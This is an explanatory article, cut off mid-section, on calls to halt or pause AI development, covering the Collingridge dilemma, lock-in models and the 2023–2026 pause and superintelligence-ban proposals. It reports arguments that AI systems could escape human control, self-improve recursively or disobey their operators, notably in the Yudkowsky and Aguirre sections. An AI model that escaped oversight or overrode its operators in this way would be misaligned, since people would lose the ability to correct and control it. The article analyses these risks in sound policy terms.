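# Calls to halt or pause AI, and the argument that a technology must be regulated before it matures

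## The argument that control is lost as a technology matures

Calls to halt or pause artificial intelligence (AI) are demands that developers stop building more capable AI systems, or that governments make them stop. A halt, or ban, ends development with no date or condition for resuming it. A pause, or moratorium, lasts until a set date or until developers meet stated conditions. Pacing, a milder measure, slows development without stopping it so that safety work can keep up. Most reasons people give for these demands concern particular dangers of AI. The argument that control is lost as a technology matures is older and more general, and comes from the study of how societies have handled earlier technologies. The sustainability writer Richard Heinberg has made this argument about AI most directly.

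According to this argument, a society can control a technology only while it is young, before people have invested money in it, built equipment for it and formed habits around it. The argument holds that AI is still young but is maturing fast, so people who want to limit it must act now.

A mature technology, in this sense, is one in wide use, with established producers, its own infrastructure and users who depend on it. The claim that control is lost as a technology matures has a strong version, that nobody can control a mature technology, and a weak version, that control is still possible but harder. A single case of a government bringing a mature technology under control would refute the strong version, but the weak version would still hold if earlier control would have been easier. If the strong version is true, a government that wants control must act before the technology matures, because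 it can do nothing afterwards. If only the weak version is true, a government can weigh the added difficulty of acting later against what it would learn by waiting.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, gave the argument its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions he began from. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know the harms, but change has become expensive and slow. Writers now call the early difficulty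 the information problem and the later one the power problem.

Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen what they would do to the air, oil reserves or social life. By the time he wrote, those effects were well known, but economies were organized around driving.

Collingridge's wording fits both versions of the claim. In the passage that Croy quotes, he calls control "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which leans towards the strong version, but he ends by saying that late control is "costly and slow", which is the weak one. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), a review of his work and its later use, shortens the quotation and leaves out the words about impossibility. A reader who saw only the shortened quotation would think he defended only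 the weak version.

The power problem is a reason to act early, but the information problem is an equally general reason to doubt that early action will address the right harm. Anyone who uses the dilemma to argue for halting AI now therefore needs a further premise, either that people already know enough about the harm or that the possible harm is so large that they should act without knowing.

The dilemma differs from the pacing problem, the observation that law changes more slowly than technology, though the two are easy to confuse. ("Pacing" here does not refer to pacing as a policy.) Larry Downes gave the pacing problem a popular form in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), writing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. A legislature that worked fast enough would solve the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's information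 problem, since a quick law can rest on a bad forecast. A technology could also develop slowly enough for any legislature to keep up, yet be hard to change by the time its harms appeared thirty years later.

### Collingridge's own remedy

Adam Thierer, an American critic of precautionary regulation, has read the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem combined with a solution, which is to control technologies pre-emptively while they are young. Many people who cite the dilemma in support of early rules read it the same way, but Collingridge drew a different conclusion.

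Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that any decision may turn out to be wrong. He held that people make decisions about a new technology under what he called ignorance, where they cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them as they can under ordinary risk. Better forecasting would not help much, so he gave up on the information problem and worked on the power problem instead. If people cannot know which decisions will prove wrong, they should prefer decisions that they can correct later. He called this quality corrigibility. A decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it costs little.

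According to Genus and Stirling, this meant in practice that a society should keep several technical options alive so that it relies on no single one. Where it cannot tell in advance what correcting a mistake would cost, it should choose options with low fixed costs, because it loses less by abandoning them. It should also prefer many small units to a few very large ones. Collingridge associated inflexible technology with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these traits in high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Such projects bring economies of scale once they are running, but they are expensive to correct if the original decision was wrong.

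None of this amounts to "regulate early". An early law can be as rigid as an early investment, and a strict rule based on a mistaken forecast would fail Collingridge's test. He also wanted people to keep monitoring entrenched technologies for as long as debate was possible. But he did not favor going ahead in every case, since he held that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. A supporter of an AI halt could build on that by arguing that some step in AI development would be irreversible. The youth of the technology would then matter much less to the argument.

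Croy objects to the remedy because flexibility costs money, and to decide how much of it to buy, a developer has to predict how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. Collingridge said nobody could make predictions of that kind. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it either. Croy answers that prediction is a matter of degree. People could foresee the consequences of the electric car in 1990 far better than anyone had foreseen those of the petrol car in 1908. He recommends that developers pursue varied options early on, including some that are easy to correct, and commit as their forecasts improve.

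If Croy is right, the dilemma is less severe, because there may be a period between ignorance and entrenchment when people know something useful and can still act with moderate effort. The length of that period will differ between technologies, and economists have built formal models of when to wait for more information. Genus and Stirling argue, however, that a preference for small steps fits badly with problems such as climate change, which seem to demand fast and broad action.

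### How entrenchment works

Entrenchment is the growth of investment, habits and interests that make a technology hard to change. Several processes produce it, and a policy that works against one may not work against another.

The simplest is sunk capital. A firm that has spent heavily on machinery and skill for one product loses much of their value if it changes course. The historian of technology Thomas Hughes found this in the papers of Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyrocompass for ships. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he writes that Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line in which it had invested heavily, so Sperry often had to start a new company as well as invent the device.

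Infrastructure then grows to match the technology. Roads, fuel stations and repair shops suit one kind of vehicle, and a rival needs its own set before it is useful to anyone. Users come to depend on this infrastructure, and suppliers may plan as if users depended on it more than they do. Collingridge described how this happens in electricity supply and called it the hedging circle. Planners fear shortages, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to plentiful power, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. Throughout, spending on efficiency or small local plants looks riskier than building large stations.

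Established producers also organise to lobby and supply regulators with experts, and they have more to lose from a change than any single member of the public has to gain. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions that govern them developed together in this way, and that the combination hinders carbon-saving technologies even where these have apparent economic advantages.

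Finally, network effects make a product more valuable to each user as the number of users grows. The survey article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the width of the track. A railway benefits more from using a given gauge when more of the lines it connects with use it too. Each company that sensibly chooses the same gauge as the others therefore strengthens the standard, even if no firm lobbies for it.

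Collingridge counted competition between firms or states as a further obstacle, because rivals racing to improve the same technology stop examining alternatives to it. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, the legal scholar Shen Wei applies this point to AI, arguing that export controls, subsidies and investment screening, which governments justify on national security grounds, also keep countries from learning from each other's rules. Rivalry would then worsen both halves of the dilemma, since states would know less about what works and be less willing to restrain themselves. Shen bases this argument on the structure of international law and does not measure how much regulatory learning has suffered.

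### Technological momentum

Hughes called the combined effect of these processes technological momentum. He studied large systems such as electricity supply, which include companies, laws, banks and engineering schools as well as machines. As such a system grows, its parts come to support one another, and the whole tends to keep its speed and direction. Hughes did not think this made technology an independent force. In an interview with the magazine American Heritage, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he rejected the idea that technology is a juggernaut and described how wary town councils in Victorian England had held up electrification for years.

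The British case shows that early control can work but can also do harm. From 1882 Parliament passed a series of laws that kept electricity supply within local government boundaries, because no single district could have controlled a system that spread across several. The laws worked as intended, but Hughes describes how they left London early in the twentieth century with 65 electrical utilities, about 70 small generating stations and 10 different frequencies, while Chicago had a single system with a few large stations. Londoners paid more for electricity and used less of it. British engineers of the time blamed the law, and Hughes agrees with them.

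American electricity supply followed the opposite course, and it is a good test of the strong version because few systems have ever been so mature. Hirsh and Sovacool trace its history from the 1890s in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*. Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago company, argued for state regulation as early as 1898. He saw that it would make his monopoly legitimate, lower the cost of borrowing and prevent the city from taking over the company. State commissions then guaranteed the utilities a nearly certain income and supervised them lightly, so early regulation added to the system's momentum. Prices fell from about 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970 (in 2004 money), and equipment makers, investors, universities and customers all had reason to want this to continue.

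The change began with engineering problems in the 1960s and 1970s, when the largest generating units, of more than 1,000 megawatts, proved unreliable and the efficiency of steam turbines stopped improving. The energy crisis of 1973 raised fuel prices. Congress then passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, a little-noticed part of which encouraged small plants that produce electricity and industrial steam together. These plants competed well on cost, which undermined the belief that only a monopoly could supply power cheaply, and legislators began to open the industry to competition. Hirsh and Sovacool find that this history fits Hughes's view that redirecting such a system takes "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion".

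A law therefore helped to change the course of a mature system. This counts against the strong version of the argument, but only partly, because Congress did not foresee most of the law's effects, and technical failure and an oil shock had already weakened the system. The law also changed who generated electricity and in what size of plant, but Americans still depended on electricity as before. Redirecting a mature technology is easier than removing it, and halting AI would be closer to removal. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting propose in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that large technical systems pass through the phases in the title after the period of momentum that Hughes described, which would mean that momentum can end.

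### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur gave lock-in a mathematical form. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. An earlier version, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the same mechanism in detail. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a single permanent choice. Half of them belong to a group that naturally prefers A, and half to a group that prefers B. A buyer's payoff from a technology is a fixed starting value plus an amount for every earlier adopter:

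payoff from A = a + r × (number who have chosen A)

payoff from B = b + r × (number who have chosen B)

For the group that prefers A, a is larger than b, and for the other group it is smaller. When r is positive, each adoption makes the technology more attractive to the next buyer, which economists call increasing returns. A buyer who prefers A will still choose B once B's lead in adopters exceeds (a − b)/r. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives this threshold step by step. Once B's lead passes that threshold, both groups choose B, every choice widens the lead, and A never recovers unless somebody intervenes.

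Suppose, for example, that one group values A at 10 and B at 8, the other values A at 8 and B at 10, and each adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The threshold is then (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20. While neither technology leads by more than 20 adopters, each group follows its own taste, and the lead changes at random, like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. On average, it takes 441 buyers for either technology to reach a lead of 21, after which everyone chooses that technology.

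Now suppose a government wants A to win and pays buyers to choose it. A buyer who prefers B must be paid 2 to make up for the starting value lost by taking A, plus 0.1 for each adopter by which B leads. The last column below shows the total the government would spend if the two groups arrived in equal numbers and it paid each buyer just enough to choose A, until A led by 21 and buyers would choose it without payment.

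| B's lead when the payments begin | Payment to one B-preferring buyer | Total to swing the market to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 41 |
| 40 | 6 | 102 |
| 200 | 22 | 2,030 |

Delay is expensive here. The payment per buyer rises in step with the lead, and the total rises faster, since a larger lead means larger payments to more people. But every payment in the table is finite, so at any lead, some payment would bring the market back. Arthur reports the same of his own model, in which small subsidies to the losing technology fail to revive it, while large ones swing the market and drive out the winner. In the 1989 version he describes lock-in as "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies", which also means that change is difficult, not impossible. The model supports the weak version of the argument, but it doesn't support the strong one unless one adds that no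 government will pay more than a certain price. That may often be true, but it is a claim about politics and needs its own evidence.

The information problem turns up in the model as well. An observer who knows every buyer's tastes, but not the order in which they will arrive, can predict that one technology will take the whole market and cannot predict which. The winner may also be the worse of the two. Arthur's best-known illustration is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers bought it, typists learned it and teachers taught it, long after the jamming had ceased to matter. (Other economists have disputed that it is much slower than its rivals.)

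The model has two limits when applied to AI. First, lock-in depends on increasing returns, which many technologies lack. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it shares the market with other sources. Arthur notes that even with increasing returns, the two technologies may end up sharing the market if the gains from further adoption level off. The second limit matters more for a halt. Arthur's buyers must choose one of two ways of doing a job, so the model closely resembles a ban on a technology that has a ready substitute. Where no substitute exists, users lose the benefit altogether, and the payments in the table would understate their loss.

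### Questions for the historical cases

Theory does not settle how much harder a technology becomes to control as it matures, so the answer has to come from cases. The legal study *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends considering what people knew about a risk separately from what power they had to control it. It lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the kinds of risk that have proved harder to manage, and that description fits AI well. The distinction between knowledge and power suggests four questions to ask about any earlier technology.

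If a credible warning came early, the information problem was milder than Collingridge supposed, and any delay that followed had other causes. The interval between the warning and the action measures how long people who could have known did nothing, which helps to distinguish slow lawmaking from a lack of knowledge. It also matters how mature the technology was when people acted. The signs of maturity are wide use, established producers, dedicated infrastructure and dependent users, and a technology may have some of these without the others. The number of years since its invention is a poor measure of maturity, since some inventions lie unused for decades.

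A law to control a technology may end its use, confine it, make it safer or merely move it to another country, and the effect may fade once the government that passed the law has left power. Successful control of a mature technology is evidence against the strong version of the argument. The weak version is harder to test because it compares how difficult late control was with how difficult early control would have been, and usually only one of the two was tried. The comparison should also include cases in which early control failed. If it often fails, the fact that AI is at an early stage is a weaker reason to act quickly than the argument assumes.

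## The calls to stop or pause AI, 2023 to 2026

### Heinberg's case for a total ban

Richard Heinberg, who spent most of his career writing about the end of fossil fuels, arrived at Collingridge's problem without mentioning Collingridge. His essay *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2024) came out in March 2024, and the website Resilience republished it on 12 October 2026, three months after his death. He scattered the argument through a long list of dangers. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

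1. When a new technology appears, societies usually wait to see its good and bad effects before they regulate it.
2. AI develops, and companies bring it to market, faster than other major technologies, while oversight moves slowly.
3. If people wait until AI has developed further, they will no longer be in charge of it and may find it impossible to regain control.
4. The dangers come from the nature of the technology and include human extinction, so correcting faults or forbidding bad uses will not remove them.
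5. Governments must therefore ban the development and use of AI everywhere, by a global treaty, and must do it now.

Heinberg supports the first premise, a generalisation about history, with three chances that he thinks societies missed. Early in the twentieth century, Americans could conceivably have stopped the spread of cars by improving public transport, which would have saved energy and, today, more than 40,000 lives a year. In mid-century, people might have prevented the atomic bomb. Later, precautionary rules could have kept toxic chemicals from spreading across the planet. Even if he is right about all three, the cases support acting early but don't show that early action has to be a ban, since his remedies for cars and chemicals are better public transport and stricter rules. Collingridge also used the car as an example, to argue that nobody in 1908 could have known what to prevent.

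Heinberg overstated one point about speed when he wrote that AI "self-evolves through machine learning". Engineers set up and run machine learning, and at the time people developed each new model. A month before Heinberg published, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, in an essay that also argues for stopping, described the loop from one generation of AI to the next as "mostly human-driven". Heinberg's other claim, that oversight was slower than research, is the pacing problem and does not depend on self-improvement.

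Heinberg's argument depends mostly on the third premise, which has two meanings that he does not separate. He writes that humanity is handing over executive control of finance, warfare, medicine and agriculture to algorithms, which is a kind of entrenchment. He also means that AI itself may escape control, which could happen in a laboratory before anyone depended on it. Only the entrenchment meaning is the maturity argument. His wording also shifts between the strong version ("will no longer be in charge") and a weaker one ("may find it impossible").

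In his fourth premise he claims that people already know enough about the harm. An argument for a halt needs this claim, and Collingridge's dilemma does not provide it. Much of his evidence concerns harms that a government could reduce by regulating particular uses of AI. For example, American financial regulators had called AI an "emerging vulnerability", the International Monetary Fund expected it to affect nearly 40 percent of jobs, and political campaigns faced deepfakes. His case for a total ban depends on the risk of extinction, for which he relies chiefly on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a study funded by the US State Department.

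Heinberg called the treaty "an enormous hurdle". Its drafters would have to identify the technical elements that make AI possible and forbid research on them everywhere. He named three precedents (guns in Tokugawa Japan, coal in medieval China and CFC chemicals in the 1980s) and thought AI would be harder than any of them. He also hoped that a successful ban might teach people and governments to accept limits in general, above all limits on fossil fuels and energy use, which he thought they should have accepted already. That hope gives him a reason to want a ban even if AI turned out to be controllable. It could also make the treaty harder to agree on, because a government worried only about AI might hesitate to join a campaign against economic growth.

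He wrote in 2024 that the window for stopping AI, "if it still exists", would soon close, but he didn't explain how to tell when it had. Anyone who read the republished essay two and a half years later could conclude either that a ban had become more urgent or that it was too late for one.

### How his view changed

In June 2023 Heinberg had been more pessimistic about stopping AI and less worried about extinction. *If You're Driving Off a Cliff, Do You Need a Faster Car?* (2023) describes AI as an accelerator of everything people already do, like money, metal weapons, writing and fossil fuels. Population and energy use per person had each grown eightfold in two centuries, and he thought the human enterprise was already too large for the planet to sustain and that AI would make it grow faster. For instance, if AI made energy production more efficient, energy would become cheaper and people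 would use more of it, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. He reported Yudkowsky's demand for an immediate shutdown but did not adopt it. He wrote then that the genie was "out of the bottle", but nine months later he wrote that humanity had one more chance.

Heinberg (2025), in *AI Utopia, AI Apocalypse, and AI Reality*, still supported the ban but gave a different reason for it. He argued that AI adds to human power when humans already have far too much power over the rest of nature, and that using that power more intelligently would probably not help. He now thought AI unlikely to destroy humanity. He expected it to run short of energy, water and materials, and to get worse as models trained on text written by other models, a process called model collapse. He predicted that society would become "systemically dependent" on AI, then suffer as AI degenerated, and then either learn to live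 without it or confine it to limited tasks.

That forecast is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay. If people can give up a technology they systemically depend on, the strong version of the maturity argument is false, although in the forecast the technology would have stopped working, which would make it easier to give up. The decline he predicted had not begun by April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks.

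### Energy, water and data centres

In his essays, Heinberg makes two environmental arguments that other writers often combine. The first is about the resources AI consumes. Data centres need electricity, water, land, copper and cement, and in 2025 he quoted an International Energy Agency projection that by 2030 the American economy would use more electricity to process data than to make all energy-intensive goods combined, including aluminium, steel, cement and chemicals. Cleaner power or a cap on construction would address at least part of this problem. The second argument is that AI speeds up the rest of the economy. Cleaner power would not address that, because a solar-powered data centre could still help a mining company dig faster.

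Both arguments would apply even to an AI system that people fully controlled. Someone who believed that people might lose control of AI would still worry about a system that used hardly any electricity.

The two groups could both support a moratorium on building data centres, which consume the resources and house the chips that train new models. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a national moratorium in November 2026, but his reason was loss of control. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he cited scientists who fear AI will become independent of human control, then called for the moratorium along with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks). A moratorium could draw on public support, since about two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres in the country, and more oppose them in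 their own communities, according to the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Such a moratorium is well suited to slowing entrenchment, because dedicated infrastructure is one sign of a mature technology. But it is a crude way to prevent dangerous models. Companies could keep training them in existing data centres or in other countries, while hospitals and shops that wanted ordinary computing would have to wait.

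### Calls to stop the largest models

The best-known call came a year before Heinberg's. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

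The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months was a minimum, and the letter doesn't clearly require the protocols to be finished before work resumes. It adds elsewhere that people should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks are manageable. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's leading researchers, signed the letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by his institute, Mila. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, declined to sign because, in Heinberg's account, he thought AI promised too many good things to put it on hold.

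The letter is mainly an answer to the pacing problem. It describes an "out-of-control race" and asks for time for rules and institutions to catch up. A six-month pause makes sense only if society can still steer AI afterward, so the letter implies that control was not about to disappear. A footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification and gain-of-function research (work that makes pathogens more dangerous) as technologies that society has paused. If those examples hold, Heinberg's first premise has exceptions.

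Yudkowsky replied in TIME the same month that a pause was not enough. In a passage Heinberg later quoted, he predicted that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present circumstances, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI that does not care will find other uses for the atoms they are made of. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and the computer clusters that carry them out. Heinberg summarised the demand more broadly, as an end to all AI research and deployment by emergency international agreement.

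Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposed a lasting limit on AI, with one cap on the computation used to train any one neural network and another on the speed at which it runs, near the level of the most capable systems of the time. Training GPT-4 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, and the computation used in the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. Aguirre chose to limit computation because it tracks capability fairly well, auditors can count it, and it requires scarce equipment that only a few companies can make. He thought people would lose little, since many useful narrow systems are far below the cap. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

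He gives several reasons why people could not control a system well beyond the cap. Developers can train a model to describe what people want, but they do not know how to make it care about what people want. A system that did care, and reliably refused to do harm, would sometimes have to disobey its operators, so they would not control it either. If one country had a superhuman system that obeyed perfectly, its rivals would see a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it. Competition between several such systems would push each owner to delegate more decisions to its system.

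Unlike Yudkowsky, Aguirre also makes the maturity argument explicitly. He writes that nobody knows how far AI can advance before the loss of control becomes unstoppable, but that the process "will only get harder to interrupt later", as systems grow more powerful and competition more intense. A company that has spent heavily on a system will be under pressure to use it, and once many people have it, it is very difficult to withdraw. He adds that a society that waits can still build superhuman AI later, while one that builds it may be unable to go back. Collingridge would have recognised this as a preference for the decision that is easier to correct.

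Aguirre admits that the cap would weaken over time. Better algorithms could get more from the same computation, and engineers might connect many permitted networks into something as dangerous as a forbidden one. Governments would later have to tighten the limits, and the tighter limits would begin to interfere with other kinds of computing.

### Calls to ban superintelligence

By 2025 most of the prominent demands had shifted their focus from a model's size to its capabilities. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and when there is also "strong public buy-in". The institute's website has listed 134,015 signatures for it, compared with 31,810 for the 2023 letter. This prohibition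 is a moratorium in form, because it would end once both conditions were met. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, made the same demand in February 2026 in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, using the more accurate word, and wanted Britain to lead in seeking an international agreement. The statement does not specify who would judge scientific consensus or how to measure public buy-in, and a government that wrote it into law would have to decide both.

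Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants a ban on superintelligent AI and names no condition for lifting it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, he says the ban should not cover AI in general, which he considers vital for defence, science and the economy. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for pacing, and Miotti replied that slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He wanted national bans, bilateral agreements and then a worldwide prohibition. Later that month, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

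By then, legislators had begun to draft such bans. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) linked the British and American bills to fears that AI systems will escape human control. The MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. More than 70 members of both Houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The American bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further than Miotti would. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

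Aguirre, now president of the Future of Life Institute, issued *Statement* (2026) while world leaders met at the United Nations. He asked every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. He also called for mandatory licences for building or releasing a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and exclusion from the market for companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

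In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not offered to slow down Meta's own work. He proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiated an agreement with China.

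In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026), a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asks researchers to stop working on recursive self-improvement and general superintelligence until there is clear evidence of safety. He concedes that nobody knows whether such systems would take control, that stopping may cause economic pain, and that China is close behind. He answers that the models already on sale have barely begun to deliver their benefits, that specialised systems can save lives without the dangerous capabilities, and that China has as much reason as anyone to want a pause. His appeal needs no legislation, but it would fail if enough researchers declined or if others replaced those who left.

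The table sets these demands side by side.

| Call | What would stop | For how long | Condition for resuming | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No firm condition, but developers would write audited safety protocols meanwhile | Developers, or governments if developers did not act quickly |
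| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large training runs | Indefinitely | None given | States, by international agreement |
| Aguirre, February 2024 | Neural networks above a cap on computation | Indefinitely | A safe way to proceed, preferably a provable one | Governments, with checks built into hardware |
| Heinberg, March 2024 | All AI development and use | Permanently | None | States, by global treaty |
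| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Miotti, September 2026 | Superintelligence | No end date | None given | Governments, by national law and international agreement |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | No end date for the ban; the pause is temporary | For the pause, federal safety rules | US government, with a new agency |
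| Aguirre, September 2026 | The most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement | No end date | None given | Each country, in its own market |
| Ansari, November 2026 | Advanced AI development (pause) and superintelligence (ban) | Not specified | None given | US Congress |
| Ralston, November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement and general superintelligence | Until there is evidence of safety | Clear evidence that the systems are safe | Researchers themselves, then a verifiable international agreement |

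Heinberg's call is the only one in the table that would take existing AI away from people who use it. The others would leave today's products on the market, and most would allow most research to continue, which makes them easier to accept. A historical case in which a government removed a technology from daily use is therefore a closer parallel to Heinberg's demand than to the others.

### Which calls depend on the maturity argument

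If AI were going to be as easy to regulate in ten years as it is today, Heinberg would lose the reason his 2024 essay gives for acting now, though he might still want a ban for the sake of the planet. Aguirre would lose one of his reasons for setting the limit so low. Yudkowsky's and Miotti's demands would hardly change, because they claim that superintelligence would be lethal whenever it was built, and their only deadline is to stop it before then.

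In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June 2026, Miotti also writes that the time to act is short and getting shorter. His evidence is that capabilities are growing much faster than the ability to understand and control them. He thinks the chance to act ends when companies build superintelligence, while Heinberg thinks it disappears gradually as people come to depend on AI. Ralston is closer to Miotti, since he fears one irreversible step after which humans would be "forever outclassed".

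The difference affects what a law should cover. A government can let every other use of AI spread if superintelligence is the only danger. But if the maturity argument is right, letting it spread is also risky, because the companies, data centres and users that accumulate in the meantime will give more people a reason to resist the ban or weaken it later. Miotti's promise to protect the rest of the industry probably helps him win votes now, but it may make the ban harder to keep. He could answer that an industry with plenty of permitted business would have less reason to fight the ban. The history of other bans offers some evidence about which effect is larger.

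That history is much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone. If a government brought leaded petrol or nuclear power under control late, that would weaken Heinberg's third premise but not Yudkowsky's prediction, because no earlier technology could have resisted its own regulation. Past cases are useful to Yudkowsky and Miotti for showing whether states have managed to keep a ban in force.

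Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Its author lists railways, cars, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA as technologies that needed a regulatory framework, and says the most successful approaches combined clear government standards with procedures that kept costs down. The author argues that AI's benefits and risks are "just coming into view", so regulators should build the expertise to test and approve the more powerful systems. This defends as sensible something close to the practice Heinberg describes in his first premise. The author also denies that AI is approaching a sudden transition to runaway superintelligence. Much of the dispute depends on that denial, because regulators can learn from early harms if harms appear gradually, but may have none to learn from if a single step can end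 human control. The reply adds that a ban could also lead to deaths, for example by preventing AI from designing vaccines, though Miotti would permit AI built for that purpose as long as it was not superintelligent.

Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying that there is no risk of superintelligence and that the danger is the people who control the software. Anyone who agrees with her has no reason to support Miotti's bill, but could still accept the argument that a technology must be regulated before it matures, since a few companies' power over a widely used technology is a form of entrenchment.

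### What pollsters have asked

The public is uneasy about AI, but recent polls show more support for slowing it than for stopping it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten respondents thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with little difference between the parties.

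A person who thinks AI is moving too quickly may want a pause, a slower pace or just better laws. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, separates these views more clearly. It found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. A large minority, 33 percent, saw a high risk of human extinction, the danger on which Yudkowsky and Miotti base their case.

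Poll wording matters because the calls differ in what they would stop. Heinberg's ban would end all AI, including the uses that half of Americans in the same October poll considered good for them personally. The Statement on Superintelligence would ban superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Aguirre wrote in 2024 that polls showed a strong majority against building machines smarter than people. Someone could consistently oppose Heinberg's ban and support the statement's, so a question about "AI development" cannot measure support for both.

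## Leaded petrol and the car

Heinberg's list of missed chances includes the car and toxic chemicals, and leaded petrol belongs to the history of both. It is also a rare example of a real pause, because in 1925 a company stopped selling this new product to the American public while scientists examined whether it was safe.

### The discovery and the first deaths

An engine knocks when some of its fuel ignites at the wrong moment, and knocking limits the engine's power. In 1916, Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), and his colleague Thomas Midgley began looking for an additive to prevent it. On 9 December 1921, their laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021), the test engine immediately ran more quietly and gave more power. Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease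 Became an International Public Health Disaster*, writes that a penny's worth would treat a gallon of petrol. GM named the product "Ethyl", which left out the word "lead".

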